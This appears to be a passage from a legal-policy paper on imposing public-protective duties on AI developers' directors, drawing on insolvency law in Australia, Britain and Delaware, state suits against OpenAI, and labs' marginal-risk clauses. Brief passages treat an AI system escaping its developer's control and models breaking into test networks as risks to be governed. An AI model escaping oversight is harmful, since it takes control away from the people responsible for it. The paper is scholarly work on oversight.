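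The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering the attorney general's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the attorney general could not see clearly what was going wrong inside the company even after a year of supervision, and whoever enforces a shift in duties would need their own access to test results and incident records.

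Florida has gone further by asking a court to hold an AI executive personally liable. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm to ChatGPT's users. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the lawsuit as the first by a state against OpenAI and its chief executive. A state can therefore pursue an AI executive's own money without any new duty, provided it can connect the executive to harm that has already happened.

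### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, tried to enforce OpenAI's mission in court. He accused OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit's charitable purpose and profiting from it. After a three-week trial, the jury found that he had sued too late. The limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims on 18 May 2026. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

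Donors and beneficiaries usually cannot sue a charity over how it uses its money, so it was unusual for Musk's case to reach trial. He had the money for a long legal fight, but the court never answered the question he raised. Few other private enforcers could afford such a case.

Those who can afford to sue may also have their own reasons for slowing a competitor down. OpenAI argued that Musk had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival business and that this should count against him, but the jurors did not need to decide the point. Still, the lawsuit did some public good, because Kolter testified at the trial about the committee's two delays before OpenAI's first annual report on its mission had appeared.

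### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tries to protect its mission by giving a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in who sits on its board. The company said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority.

Once chosen, the directors have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. Letting the trustees choose directors avoids arguments over which decisions count as safety decisions, because a director they trust is present for all of them. But unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees cannot block a particular release. If they dislike the board's decisions, their main remedy is to choose different directors, which may take longer than a release.

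The trust has no outside enforcer comparable to the attorneys general. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust could be enforced by the company and by shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. A large supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a precaution in case an experimental structure failed, but it gives final control to the people the trust is meant to restrain.

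*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that OpenAI's or Anthropic's governance structure will hold, because the companies designed these structures to resist pressure from shareholders, not from suppliers and employees like those who brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's trustees can replace a director but not the engineers or the companies that supply its computing power.

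### How the public differs from creditors

Creditors can't lose more than they are owed. When a company fails, its liquidator can identify the creditors, add up their claims and ask the directors to repay what they wrongly gave away. Mr Dodd could put West Mercia's creditors back where they would have been by repaying £4,000, but no director could do the same for the victims of a pandemic.

Someone who is injured by an AI system and has a good legal claim becomes an involuntary creditor of the developer, like the people and agencies with claims over the Fox River. If the company then approached insolvency, the creditor duty in Britain or Singapore would protect that person along with the banks. But the duty depends on a claim, and nobody has one before a disaster, so it doesn't cover the people who most need protection at a capability threshold, who will become creditors only if the directors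 decide badly.

American bankruptcy law has dealt with part of this problem. People exposed to asbestos may fall ill decades later, after the company responsible has settled with everyone who was already sick. When an asbestos company sets up a trust to pay claims and wants protection from later lawsuits, the court must appoint a representative for people who have not yet made a claim. Those people had already been exposed, and an actuary could estimate how many would become ill. Neither is true of the potential victims of an AI disaster, but the practice does show that people can have legal representation before anyone can identify them.

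The law would also have to decide whose interests the representative should defend, because members of the public have conflicting interests. Instead of "the public", it could specify people outside the company who might suffer death, serious injury or major loss of property because of its systems. Directors could not then satisfy the duty by pointing to people who would benefit from those systems.

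That definition leans towards caution because it leaves out patients whom a powerful model might cure. This is tolerable under a duty to weigh interests, because directors would still consider shareholders, who profit when a product cures people. Shareholders profit less than society gains, so some good projects would still look worse than they should. Under a mission-only rule, the same definition would be much too strict. Directors would have to exclude shareholders and consider only potential victims, so they could hardly justify taking any risk.

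### Why suing afterwards is too weak

Liquidators sue after the damage is done. For AI directors that would provide little deterrence, because directors can be judgment-proof too. Imagine a director who will make $5 million if a launch goes well, and who has a fortune of $50 million that a court would take after a catastrophe. The director gains on average as long as

(1 − p) × 5 > p × 50

so the launch is worthwhile to the director unless the chance of disaster, p, exceeds about 9%. Society's limit in the earlier example was 0.5%. Insurance would make the threat weaker still, as Boeing's settlement suggests.

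Holding directors liable for the decision itself would work better. If a director approved a launch without the required tests, and there was a 20% chance that a court would find out and impose the same $50 million loss, the expected penalty would be $10 million. That is twice the possible gain, and the director would face it even if the launch caused no harm. A liquidator has no use for such a claim because it recovers nothing for creditors. Someone enforcing a duty to the public would need it, along with the power to seek a court order before a release.

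Schwarcz's draft statute for banks would give private citizens who sue on the government's behalf a share of the proceeds. Similar rewards make sense for AI companies because employees are often the first to know that something is wrong. But a dangerous launch that causes no harm produces no damages to share, so an AI statute would have to set fixed penalties and pay informants from those.

### Choosing an enforcer

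Armour and Gordon's argument about banks suggests that diversified shareholders could enforce the duty, since a disaster at one company would hurt their other investments. An index fund could easily meet the $2 million requirement for suing over the balancing duty at Anthropic. But it would pay all the costs of the case and share the benefits with every other investor. It would also have no reason to consider harm that didn't affect its portfolio.

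An attorney general can issue subpoenas, already represents the public, and does not need to make a profit from a lawsuit. But state officials also have local interests, and their voters are only a small part of "all of humanity". California's agreement with OpenAI begins with praise for the company's jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. Delaware earns a large part of its income from companies that incorporate there and could leave. The attorney general's staff would also need technical help, and California's right to hire experts at the foundation's expense covers only the corporate changes that require 21 days' notice, not the testing of models.

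A specialist regulator could employ people who understand the tests and could compare developers' results. Schwarcz's duty already relies on an official body to designate the firms it covers. But if the regulator had approved a system that later proved dangerous, it would find it difficult to sue the directors, because that would mean admitting that its own staff had missed the problem too.

A representative appointed only to defend the potential victims would have fewer conflicts of interest. OpenAI's safety committee is a partial model, because it can see the company's safety information and stop a release. But the foundation's board chooses the committee's members, and most of the board's members also run the company. A court or a regulator could appoint the representative instead, with a budget that the company funds but does not control. The regulator could supply the test results, and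 the attorney general could sue later if directors hid something.

The representative would need to be told about a model as soon as the duty began and be able to go before a judge within days. OpenAI released Astra two days after it formally concluded that the model had crossed the company's Critical threshold, so a representative would barely have had time to read the test results.

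## Tests that compare continuing with stopping

A judge deciding whether to block a dangerous release would need to know whether the public would be safer if the developer stopped. Australian judges can have to make a similar comparison for insolvent companies. Directors there can avoid liability for carrying on if they had a plan reasonably likely to turn out better than calling in an administrator or liquidator at once.

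### Australia's ban and its exception

Section 588G of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors to prevent their company from taking on debts while it is insolvent. Directors who fail may have to pay those debts themselves if they knew of reasonable grounds to suspect insolvency, or if a reasonable director in their position would have known. Courts can also fine them or ban them from managing companies, and a dishonest breach is a crime. The Act uses a cash-flow test, under which a company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts on time. Even experts and experienced judges struggle to say exactly when a company became insolvent, according to the Australian Treasury's *Review of the Insolvent Trading Safe Harbour* (2021).

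The ban covers debts, but a claim for damages does not count as a debt if nobody has yet fixed the amount. Lenders and suppliers therefore get more protection than accident victims, and an AI law that copied this wording would leave out most of the people at risk from a dangerous system.

By 2017 the Australian government believed that fear of personal liability was driving directors to put companies into administration that could have survived. Parliament therefore added section 588GA, a safe harbour rule that protects directors from liability if they meet stated conditions.

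1. A director starts to suspect that the company is insolvent or may become so.
2. The director starts working on a plan that is "reasonably likely" to produce a "better outcome" for the company.
3. "Better" means better than the immediate appointment of an administrator or liquidator.
4. While the director pursues the plan, he or she is not personally liable for debts that the company takes on in connection with it or, since 2024, in the ordinary course of business.
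5. The protection ends if the director abandons the plan or takes too long to act on it, if the plan stops being reasonably likely to produce a better outcome, or if an administrator or liquidator takes over.

A court deciding whether a plan was good enough may consider whether the director kept track of the company's finances, guarded against misconduct by staff, made sure the company kept proper records, took advice from someone suitably qualified, and worked on a restructuring plan. None of these is compulsory, and a director who did all five could still lose. As preconditions, the company must be substantially up to date with what it owes its employees and with its tax filings.

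Under the official explanation of the 2017 law, a better outcome can be "reasonably likely" even if its chance is 50% or less, as long as that chance is "fair", "sufficient" or "worth noting" and not "fanciful or remote". Many advisers assumed a much higher standard, that the outcome had to be more likely than not.

Directors also carry only an evidential burden, which means they must point to evidence that suggests a reasonable possibility that they qualify. The person suing them must then show that they do not. Merely stating that the plan looked promising is not enough, and directors who withhold the company's records from a liquidator cannot later use those records in their defence.

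The safe harbour also covers some rules against disposing of company property at creditors' expense. However, the law firm HFW notes in *Australia directors duties in the insolvency context* that it is no defence to a claim that directors breached the separate creditor duty. An AI safe harbour could have the same limit, protecting a developer's directors from liability under one rule but not under all others.

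### Better for whom

The definition of a better outcome mentions only the company. Several firms asked the Treasury's review panel what that meant. Deloitte asked about a restructuring that would pay creditors less than a liquidation but keep the business open, its suppliers in work and its staff employed.

The panel thought directors could take jobs and suppliers into account, but should give heavy weight to how much creditors would get back. It saw no need to add creditors to the definition, because directors of a company in that condition must already consider them. It also refused to require that every class of creditor be better off, since that would make most rescues too complicated to attempt.

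The law firm King & Wood Mallesons suggested concentrating on the people whose money the decision puts at risk. These may be the shareholders if the company is struggling but solvent, the unsecured creditors if it cannot pay its bills but its assets still cover its debts, or the secured lenders if its assets have fallen below its debts. By the same reasoning, an AI developer near a threshold should consider mainly how its decision would affect its potential victims.

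The panel also discussed what directors should compare their plan with. Some firms wanted liquidation to be the only alternative that counted, but almost any plan will look like an improvement if directors can choose a bad enough alternative. In the panel's example, bondholders would get 20 cents in the dollar in a liquidation. They propose to exchange their debt for shares through an administration, and creditors would probably vote for the deal. Directors who compare their own plan only with liquidation need to beat just 20 cents, although a better offer is available. The panel therefore wanted directors to consider any alternative with a real prospect of happening.

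The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Review of the Insolvent Trading Safe Harbour* (2022) accepted nine of the panel's fourteen recommendations. Parliament enacted four of those in the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Delivering Better Financial Outcomes and Other Measures) Act 2024* (2024). These were small changes that left the definition of a better outcome as it was. The Australian Government (2026) announced in August that it would consider the rest after an inquiry by the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body. One delayed reform would stop directors from relying on private papers, such as advice they had commissioned, unless they had given those papers to the liquidator at the start.

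### What the courts have done with it

Australian judges have said very little about the comparison. In *Re Balmz* (2020), a Victorian court ordered the directors of a café company that had not filed tax statements for years to pay more than A$100,000. Harris's *The limits of safe harbour protection* calls it the first ruling on the safe harbour, but the Australian Treasury's panel noted that the court did not interpret the provisions in any depth. In 2025 a Queensland court cut a claim against a director by about A$524,000, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Insolvent trading* (2026). That director relied on a temporary pandemic safe harbour, which did not require a plan.

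The most useful case so far is *Octet Finance v MacGregor* (2026), although it was about misleading statements rather than insolvent trading. Mrs Mac's, a pie manufacturer, was looking for new investors with the safe harbour in mind. It eventually sold most of its business, which repaid its main bank, Westpac, in full but left little for unsecured creditors, including Octet, which had lent the company about A$3.9 million. Octet sued the finance chief and six directors because the finance chief had told it to expect repayment and did not tell it when that became unlikely.

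Octet argued that the directors had used the safe harbour for their own benefit. The judge disagreed, holding that the safe harbour exists to encourage solutions that are better for the company, as Sladen Legal's *A tale of safe harbour and misleading and deceptive conduct* explains. Octet also argued that it would have stopped lending if it had known the truth, and that Westpac would then have paid it off or shared some security to save the sale. The judge would not assume that Westpac would have done either. Octet won A$37,779.46 from the finance chief and nothing from the directors. Pinsent Masons' *Silence, ‘safe harbour’ and the limits of creditor protection in Australia* attributes the small award largely to Octet's speculative account of what might have happened.

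The judge would not guess what Westpac would have done, even though it was a bank with an obvious financial interest and a documented deal to consider. It will be much harder to guess what a secretive AI company would do if its competitor stopped. However, Octet lost partly because it had to prove its case. Under the safe harbour, the same uncertainty would help the directors, because the other side has to disprove their account.

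### Wrongful trading and the price of not stopping

British directors face a stricter test once their company has no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration. Under section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986, a court can order directors who knew or ought to have known this to contribute to the company's assets. They have a defence only if they satisfy the court that they took every step they ought to have taken to minimise the potential loss to creditors. Directors whose plan was better than closing immediately still have no defence if they should have seen that another plan would lose creditors less.

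*Wright v Chappell* (2024) concerned the collapse of BHS, a chain of department stores. A company led by Dominic Chappell bought BHS for £1 in March 2015, and BHS went into administration in April 2016. In the High Court, Mr Justice Leech rejected the liquidators' earlier dates for the start of wrongful trading and settled on 8 September 2015. He ordered two directors, Lennart Henningson and Dominic Chandler, to pay £6.5 million each.

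The judge also held that the two men had breached their ordinary duties on 26 June 2015, when BHS took an expensive loan and they failed to consider its creditors properly. He found that BHS would have gone into administration then if they had considered them properly. They therefore owed compensation for the growth in creditors' losses after June, which the judge later set at about £110 million. This was a trial judge's decision, so higher courts need not follow it.

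The duty to consider creditors is less demanding than the duty to minimise their losses, but it led to a much larger award, partly because it began more than ten weeks earlier. The directors had wide freedom in how they weighed creditors' interests, but they lost because they had not really weighed them.

The court could calculate the cost of the delay because accountants could estimate BHS's assets and debts at different dates. A court would have no such figures for a dangerous AI release that happened to do no harm. If the release caused a disaster, the court would know the size of the damage but would still have to decide how much would have happened anyway.

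### A developer with a careless rival

Suppose a developer is close to a threshold for hacking ability. It wants to continue, with safeguards, and argues that halting would only let a less careful rival reach the threshold first. It also thinks an early release would help defenders repair their software before the rival's model arrives. The table gives invented estimates of the chance of a catastrophe over the next two years. Each total is the sum of the two chances, which is accurate enough when both are small.

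| What the developer does | Risk from its own model | Risk from the rival's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with safeguards | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Halts | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Delays three months to improve safeguards | 0.4% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Keeps the model for internal use | 0.3% | 3% | 3.3% |
| Lets a regulator decide for both companies | 0.3% | 1% | 1.3% |

Continuing makes a catastrophe one percentage point less likely than halting does. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, that reduction is worth $100 billion to the public on average. Directors would therefore pass a test like Australia's if halting were the only alternative, but they would fail a test like Britain's because a three-month delay would be safer than continuing on schedule.

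Handing the decision to a regulator gives the best result, but only if the regulator can restrain both companies. If the rival is in a country the regulator cannot reach, this option may be little better than halting. The result for internal use depends just as heavily on the assumptions. In the table, internal use does worse than a release because defenders outside the company get less help. But if a release cut the rival's risk only to 3.2%, and internal use cut it to 3.6%, the totals would be 4.2% for continuing, 4% for halting and 3.9% for internal use, making continuing the worst choice.

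The time horizon can reverse the result too. Suppose the rival is six months away, and all the risk from the developer's own model falls before then. A judge who looked only six months ahead would see a 1% risk from continuing and none from halting. Over two years, continuing looks better, with a total risk of 3% against 4% for halting, but over five years it might look worse again. If the release spurred both companies to build another generation of models, adding 3%, the total would be 6%. After a halt, the rival might have no reason to hurry, and the total could stay at 4%.

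It also matters whose outcome the judge considers. The owners would rather continue, because a halt gives the market to the rival. On the developer's estimates, people who could be hurt by either model should also want the developer to continue. But anyone considering only the harm this developer might cause would compare 1% with zero and tell it to stop. That is closer to how courts usually think about responsibility. A factory owner who poisons a river cannot normally escape liability by showing that a dirtier factory would have opened on the same site.

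The last section suggested defining potential victims as people who might suffer because of the company's own systems. Under that definition, the argument about the rival would never succeed. Lawmakers who wanted to allow it would have to tell directors to count people at risk from other companies' systems too.

Even then, the Australian standard of proof would be far too low. The benefit of arriving first is the least certain estimate in the table. Suppose the directors think there is a 30% chance that this benefit is real, and a 70% chance that the rival's model will be just as dangerous whatever they do. Continuing carries a total risk of 3% if the benefit is real and 5% if it is not, for a weighted average of 4.4%, compared with 4% from halting. Yet a 30% chance of a better outcome is hardly fanciful or remote, so the directors could pass the test with a plan that made the public less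 safe on average.

The "reasonably likely" test measures the chance of an improvement but leaves out how bad things will be if it does not happen. In insolvency, the harm from this omission is limited because creditors can lose only what the company owes them. An AI version would have to compare the average result of continuing with that of stopping, including the small chance of a very large loss.

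### Marginal-risk clauses

Some developers have put a version of this argument into their safety frameworks. Their marginal-risk clauses let them relax their safeguards because rivals' systems already pose a similar risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company lower its own requirements for a capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep stronger safeguards than the other company has, and back up that claim with evidence.

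Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote. If a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, so competitors' behaviour now affects most of its commitments instead of mattering only in one exception.

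Meta's 2025 framework made the comparison part of its threshold. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that matched a dangerous system already in use might not have reached that level.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than the argument in the worked example. It applies only after another company has developed or released a dangerous system, so there is a system to examine. Anthropic's footnote also covered a competitor that was about to cross a threshold, which requires a prediction. The hypothetical developer relies on two predictions, one of them about how much its own early release would help.

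The reasoning behind these clauses is strongest for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a virus needs only one model that will provide it, so a second careless release may add little danger. The reasoning is much weaker when the worry is that a system will escape its developer's control, because every such system is a separate danger. Two systems that each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster together carry a risk of almost 4%. OpenAI's clause covers both cases because it applies to all the abilities the company tracks, including AI self-improvement, where a rival's recklessness is a poor justification.

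Small increases in risk also add up. If ten developers each add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, each may honestly call its own contribution insignificant, but together they add two points, or $200 billion of expected harm. Each new release raises the baseline risk against which the next developer measures its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival helps only a little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

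### The case for listening to the developer

A law that required a company to stop regardless of its rivals' progress could make the world more dangerous. If a careless competitor is six months behind, forcing a careful company to halt may only mean that the competitor builds the system first. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause.

The prediction is plausible for hacking, because models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the AI Security Institute's test networks in 2026. If either company had halted, such abilities would probably still have appeared before long. This does not show that the other company was less careful, which is the part of the argument a developer would find hardest to prove.

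Australia's reason for creating the safe harbour also favours the developer. Directors stopped too soon because they risked punishment for continuing but not for stopping. An AI law that punished every decision to continue could also make developers stop too soon, and the public would lose the medical research or software repairs that a safe system might have provided.

### Why a court should be hard to persuade

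Insolvency specialists have closed many companies, so they can estimate what would happen if another one closed. They know roughly what stock fetches in a forced sale, how much redundancy pay will fall due and what a liquidator will charge. For a large company, they usually prepare a statement that compares each asset's book value with what it would probably raise. The Australian Treasury's panel thought that someone with this experience would be needed in most cases. Nobody has comparable experience of halting an AI system near a catastrophic threshold. A 1% chance of disaster also has no market price against which a judge could check the developer's figures.

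The more serious difficulty is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose two equally careful companies each have a model with an actual risk of 2%. Each overrates itself and distrusts the other, so each fills in the table above with 1% for its own model and 4% for its rival's if it halts. Both boards can honestly conclude that continuing is safer. If both continue, the public faces a risk of about 4%, which would have been zero if both had stopped. This is the race that Tan describes, in which each company treats its rival's next move as fixed.

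A statute could reduce this problem by requiring courts to consider what would happen if every developer under the same law halted at the same threshold, rather than if one developer halted alone. The two companies in the example would then both have to stop. Directors could still use a rival abroad as an excuse to continue, but not a domestic competitor that faced the same rule.

A developer whose rivals are beyond the law's reach should be able to make the argument, but on stricter terms than Australia's. It should have to prove its case in full, because it has evidence that the public lacks. It should have to show that continuing is better than halting and better than any realistic delay, internal use or handover. In Australia, a company that has fallen behind on wages and tax filings cannot use the safe harbour. Similarly, a developer that has skipped its safety tests or failed to report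 incidents should not be able to claim that it is more careful than its rivals.

The permission should also lapse when the reason for continuing no longer holds, for example because the rival's project has failed or slipped by a year. An Australian director similarly loses protection once a rescue plan stops looking realistic. The directors should have to file their estimates before the decision, and a court should refuse to consider any they produce afterwards. This would stop directors from inventing a dangerous rival after something had gone wrong, although the estimates could still be inaccurate, and a board that wanted to continue could still commission flattering ones.

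Australian directors use the safe harbour in private. In 2023 a parliamentary committee declined to recommend making it public, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, partly because news that a company was in trouble could lead the people it deals with to act in ways that quickly caused it to fail. AI developers have a weaker case for secrecy. They may need to keep technical details from attackers, but publishing the claim that a named rival is careless and close to a dangerous threshold would not bring the catastrophe nearer. It would also let the rival reply and perhaps show that its safeguards were better.

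## What happened when duties shifted

Rules like these are useful only if they change how directors behave. The best evidence comes from Delaware, where Chancellor Allen's 1991 opinion in *Credit Lyonnais* led many lawyers to believe that directors of a struggling company owed some duty to its creditors. Economists have treated the opinion as a natural experiment because it changed the rules for one group of companies but not for a similar group.

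### Delaware companies after 1991

Becker and Strömberg compared public companies incorporated in Delaware, where the opinion applied, with American public companies incorporated elsewhere. Their data for 1991 covered 6,608 companies, about 44% of them incorporated in Delaware. A company can incorporate in Delaware and do all its business in Texas, so the two groups faced much the same markets.

Between 1989 and 1991, Delaware companies raised new money from shareholders worth an average of 4.4% of their assets a year, and other companies raised 4.0%. Between 1992 and 1994, the figures were 7.5% and 5.8%. Both groups raised more, so something other than the ruling must explain part of the increase. But the Delaware figure rose by 3.1 percentage points and the other by 1.8, and the 1.3-point difference is a first estimate of the ruling's effect. The estimate is sound only if the two figures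 would have changed by the same amount without the ruling.

The new duty was supposed to matter only near insolvency, so Becker and Strömberg also split companies by their distance to default. This is roughly the number of standard deviations a company's assets would have to fall before they were worth less than its debts. A company whose assets are worth twice its debts has a distance of about 3.5 if the value of those assets typically moves by 20% a year, and about 7 if it moves by 10%. They split the companies at a distance of 4, which put about half in each group, so many of the companies in the group closer to default were in no real trouble.

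The table shows how Delaware companies changed relative to the others, after adjustments for size, profitability, debt and permanent differences between companies.

| | Nearer to distress | Further from distress |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending each year | Up 0.48% of assets | Up 0.31% of assets, on weaker evidence |
| Net new money from shareholders | Up 0.89% of assets | No clear change |
| Dividends and share buybacks | No clear change | No clear change |
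| Volatility of earnings | Down 0.76 percentage points | Up 0.66 percentage points |

For a company nearer to distress with $1 billion of assets, this means spending almost $5 million more a year on things like buildings and equipment, and raising almost $9 million more from shareholders. The extra spending was about 7% of the average company's capital budget, and volatility fell by about a ninth of its average.

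Myers's theory of debt overhang predicts the first two changes if directors start to care about lenders. After 1991, Delaware boards seem to have become more willing to make investments that partly benefit lenders. The drop in volatility suggests that they also gambled less.

### Why shareholders gained

Lenders seem to have noticed the ruling. Bond contracts often contain covenants, which are promises by the borrower that limit actions such as taking on more debt. In a sample of 4,173 bonds, the chance that a new Delaware bond had any covenants fell by about 11 percentage points after the ruling, relative to other bonds, and the number of covenants fell by about 14%. For 587 of the bonds, Becker and Strömberg could also measure how close the issuer was to default, and the drop was concentrated among the issuers closer to it. Delaware companies also borrowed slightly more.

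On 30 December 1991, the day the ruling became public, shares in Delaware companies rose 0.61 percentage points more than other shares. The ruling favoured creditors, but shareholders may have profited because it served as a believable promise that their companies would not gamble. The owners in Jensen and Meckling's analysis would have gained from such a promise.

Share price changes in the last days of December are hard to interpret because investors often trade for tax reasons. Becker and Strömberg therefore checked the same days in 28 years. The one-day gain was the second largest, and the five-day gain of 2.06 points was the largest. When they gave big companies more weight, the five-day gain shrank to 0.55 points, so small companies accounted for much of it.

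An AI developer's shareholders could not expect the same reward, because the public cannot offer the company easier terms in return for a more careful board. Many shareholders would see mainly the cost, so they would have good reason to want a board that did only the legal minimum.

### Results that did not fit

Dividends and buybacks did not change, although paying shareholders is the most obvious way to hurt creditors, as the AWA and OP3 cases showed. Becker and Strömberg suggest that covenants may already have stopped weak companies from paying out much.

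Interest costs did not change either, although lenders who felt safer should have charged less. The study could only estimate these costs by dividing each company's total interest by its total debt, which is a poor measure of the rate on a new loan. The evidence that lenders rewarded Delaware companies therefore comes from covenants and how much the companies borrowed.

Oddly, earnings became more volatile at Delaware companies further from distress. The ruling should hardly have affected these companies, and Becker and Strömberg say they have no good explanation. If some unknown cause was responsible, another could have made earnings less volatile at weak companies. Across all companies, the volatility of earnings did not change. Two other measures of risk, based on share prices, did fall, but the study could not reliably compare weak and healthy companies on those.

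The fall in earnings volatility also depends on how one identifies distressed companies. Becker and Strömberg tried three alternatives to distance to default. Investment increased under all three, but volatility fell only under the one that sorted companies by how much they had borrowed. When they widened the comparison to five years on each side of the ruling, the fall in volatility was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that directors took less risk, which is the finding that matters most for AI, is therefore the least robust.

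Even a solid fall in volatility would be weak evidence of lower catastrophe risk, because the measure uses only eight quarters of earnings. A developer with perfectly steady profits and a 0.1% chance each quarter of causing a disaster would have a 99.2% chance of getting through eight quarters without one, and it would then look completely safe on this measure.

The increase in investment is also hard to apply to AI. Weak companies in 1991 were investing too little, and additional spending generally made their lenders safer. A leading AI developer may be spending too little on safety research, and if so, a similar push to invest would help. But the developer could also spend the money on a larger training run, and the Delaware figures cannot show which a board would choose.

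### Franker accounts and more false alarms

The ruling may also have changed how companies reported bad news. *Debtholders' Demand for Conservatism* (Aier, Chen and Pevzner, 2014) found that Delaware companies near insolvency adopted more conservative accounting, which broadly means recognising losses sooner than gains. The change was larger at companies with stronger boards, which suggests that directors brought it about.

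Auditors also reacted, although their own duties had not changed. An auditor adds a "going concern" warning to its report on a company's accounts when it seriously doubts that the company will survive the next year. *Third-Party Consequences of Changes in Managerial Fiduciary Duties* (Tan, Ramalingegowda and Yu, 2022) found that these warnings became more common at Delaware companies near insolvency after the ruling, but so did false alarms. It found no change in audit risk, which is broadly the chance that an auditor approves accounts that are seriously wrong.

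A duty to the public could have similar effects on the people who test AI models. If directors could be held liable, they might ask for more pessimistic reports, and outside testers might be quicker to raise the alarm. Pessimistic reports would help an enforcer who had to rely on the developer's evidence. But there would also be more false alarms, on top of those that an early trigger already causes.

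These studies all use the same ruling, so they are less independent than they look. If Delaware companies near insolvency were changing in the early 1990s for some other reason, that could have biased all of the results.

### When Delaware took the duty back

Delaware's courts later provided a second test when *Production Resources* in 2004 and *Gheewalla* in 2007 cut back creditors' power to sue directors, leaving them with very little. If the threat of those lawsuits had made boards more careful, the earlier changes should have reversed.

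Becker and Strömberg looked for a reversal and found no significant effect, either for each case separately or for the two together. They mention this only briefly and do not publish the figures. They attribute the result to the later rulings breaking less sharply with existing law, and to law firms still telling directors of troubled companies to take special care. The timing was also poor, because the combined test compared 2002–2004 with 2008–2010, when a financial crisis was overwhelming most other influences on how companies invested and borrowed.

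Allen's opinion also gave directors a defence against shareholders who thought them too cautious, and the later cases left that defence in place. If the result is right, directors' behaviour may have changed because boards that already wanted to be careful now felt free to be, rather than because of lawsuits by creditors.

That would weaken the case for the AI proposal, because AI developers' directors already have this freedom under the business judgment rule. If the main benefit of the 1991 ruling came from protecting cautious boards, a new duty might add little beyond making directors aware of the freedom they already have. If it came from fear of being sued, the duty would need an enforcer whom directors took seriously. The studies of the ruling cannot separate these two effects.

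### Start-ups after Trados

A later Delaware case moved directors' duties in the opposite direction, towards the people who gain from taking risks. Start-up investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid a fixed sum first when the company is sold. Founders and employees usually hold common shares and get what is left.

Suppose the investors are owed the first $50 million, and a buyer offers exactly that. If the company waits a year, it has an even chance of being worth $80 million or $20 million. Selling now gives the investors $50 million and the common shareholders nothing. Waiting gives the investors $35 million on average and the common shareholders $15 million. The company is worth $50 million on average either way, but the investors want to sell and the common shareholders want to wait. The preferred shares work much like debt here, and the disagreement resembles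 the one in Allen's footnote.

In *Trados*, investors on a start-up's board approved a sale that paid the preferred shareholders and left nothing for the common ones. Bian, Li and Nigro (2022) explain in *Conflicting Fiduciary Duties and Fire Sales of VC-backed Start-ups* that Delaware law had let such a board favour the preferred shareholders before the case. The 2013 judgment put common shareholders first. The directors still won, because the judge found that the common shares had probably been worth nothing.

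Venture capital funds usually have to return their investors' money after about 12 years, so they come under pressure to sell whatever they still own. Bian and colleagues found that companies sold when a fund was 11 to 13 years old fetched about 30% less than comparable companies. After *Trados*, ageing funds became less likely to make such sales. Where the pressure had been greatest, most of its effect on the number of sales disappeared. The change came from start-ups incorporated in Delaware, so a general shift in the industry is a less likely explanation.

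Directors had also won *Credit Lyonnais*. Neither judgment made a director pay anything, yet companies seem to have changed their behavior after both. This is the best support for the first part of the fifth premise, because it suggests that boards respond to their lawyers' advice about a duty even when successful lawsuits are rare. Becker and Strömberg similarly think that in 1991 lawyers' and directors' beliefs about the law mattered more than whether those beliefs were correct.

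However, common shareholders like those in *Trados* are well placed to enforce the duty. They often work at the company, know when a sale is coming and can delay it by threatening to sue. Members of the public, by contrast, would usually hear about a dangerous model only after its release.

The ruling also had drawbacks. Ageing funds returned cash to their investors more slowly, and American venture funds shrank relative to foreign ones. In a 2023 summary, Bian and colleagues report that companies in the United States also raised less money, but they decline to say whether the ruling was worth it overall. An AI duty that applied in only one country could likewise push investors towards developers elsewhere. In the kind of race that Tan models, this could strengthen the rivals whom a careful board worries about.

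### Australia's success stories

Australia's safe harbour rule relaxes directors' liability instead of extending it. When the Treasury's review panel examined the rule in 2021, most of the people it heard from thought it was working, at least for larger companies. They said boards now spent more time on saving the business and less on protecting themselves.

ARITA, the professional body for Australia's insolvency practitioners, surveyed its members and received 108 responses. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 76% said their safe harbour work had led to a successful rescue without a formal insolvency process, 40% reported a successful rescue through a formal process, and 27% said a company they had advised had gone into liquidation. These figures add up to more than 100% because they count advisers, many of whom had worked for several companies. An adviser with one success and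 four failures could be counted in the 76%.

Other evidence came from firms describing their own work. Vantage, an advisory firm, reported 23 engagements covering 195 companies and more than 5,000 employees. It counted 18 as successes, of which 13 avoided formal insolvency and five used a formal process as part of the rescue. The other five ended in liquidation.

The Turnaround Management Association, another professional body, sent in 55 case studies from 20 contributors. In 85% of them the company restructured without going into formal insolvency, and only two ended in liquidation. The 85% is based on all 55 companies, including seven that had not used the safe harbour, so it does not show whether the safe harbour made a difference.

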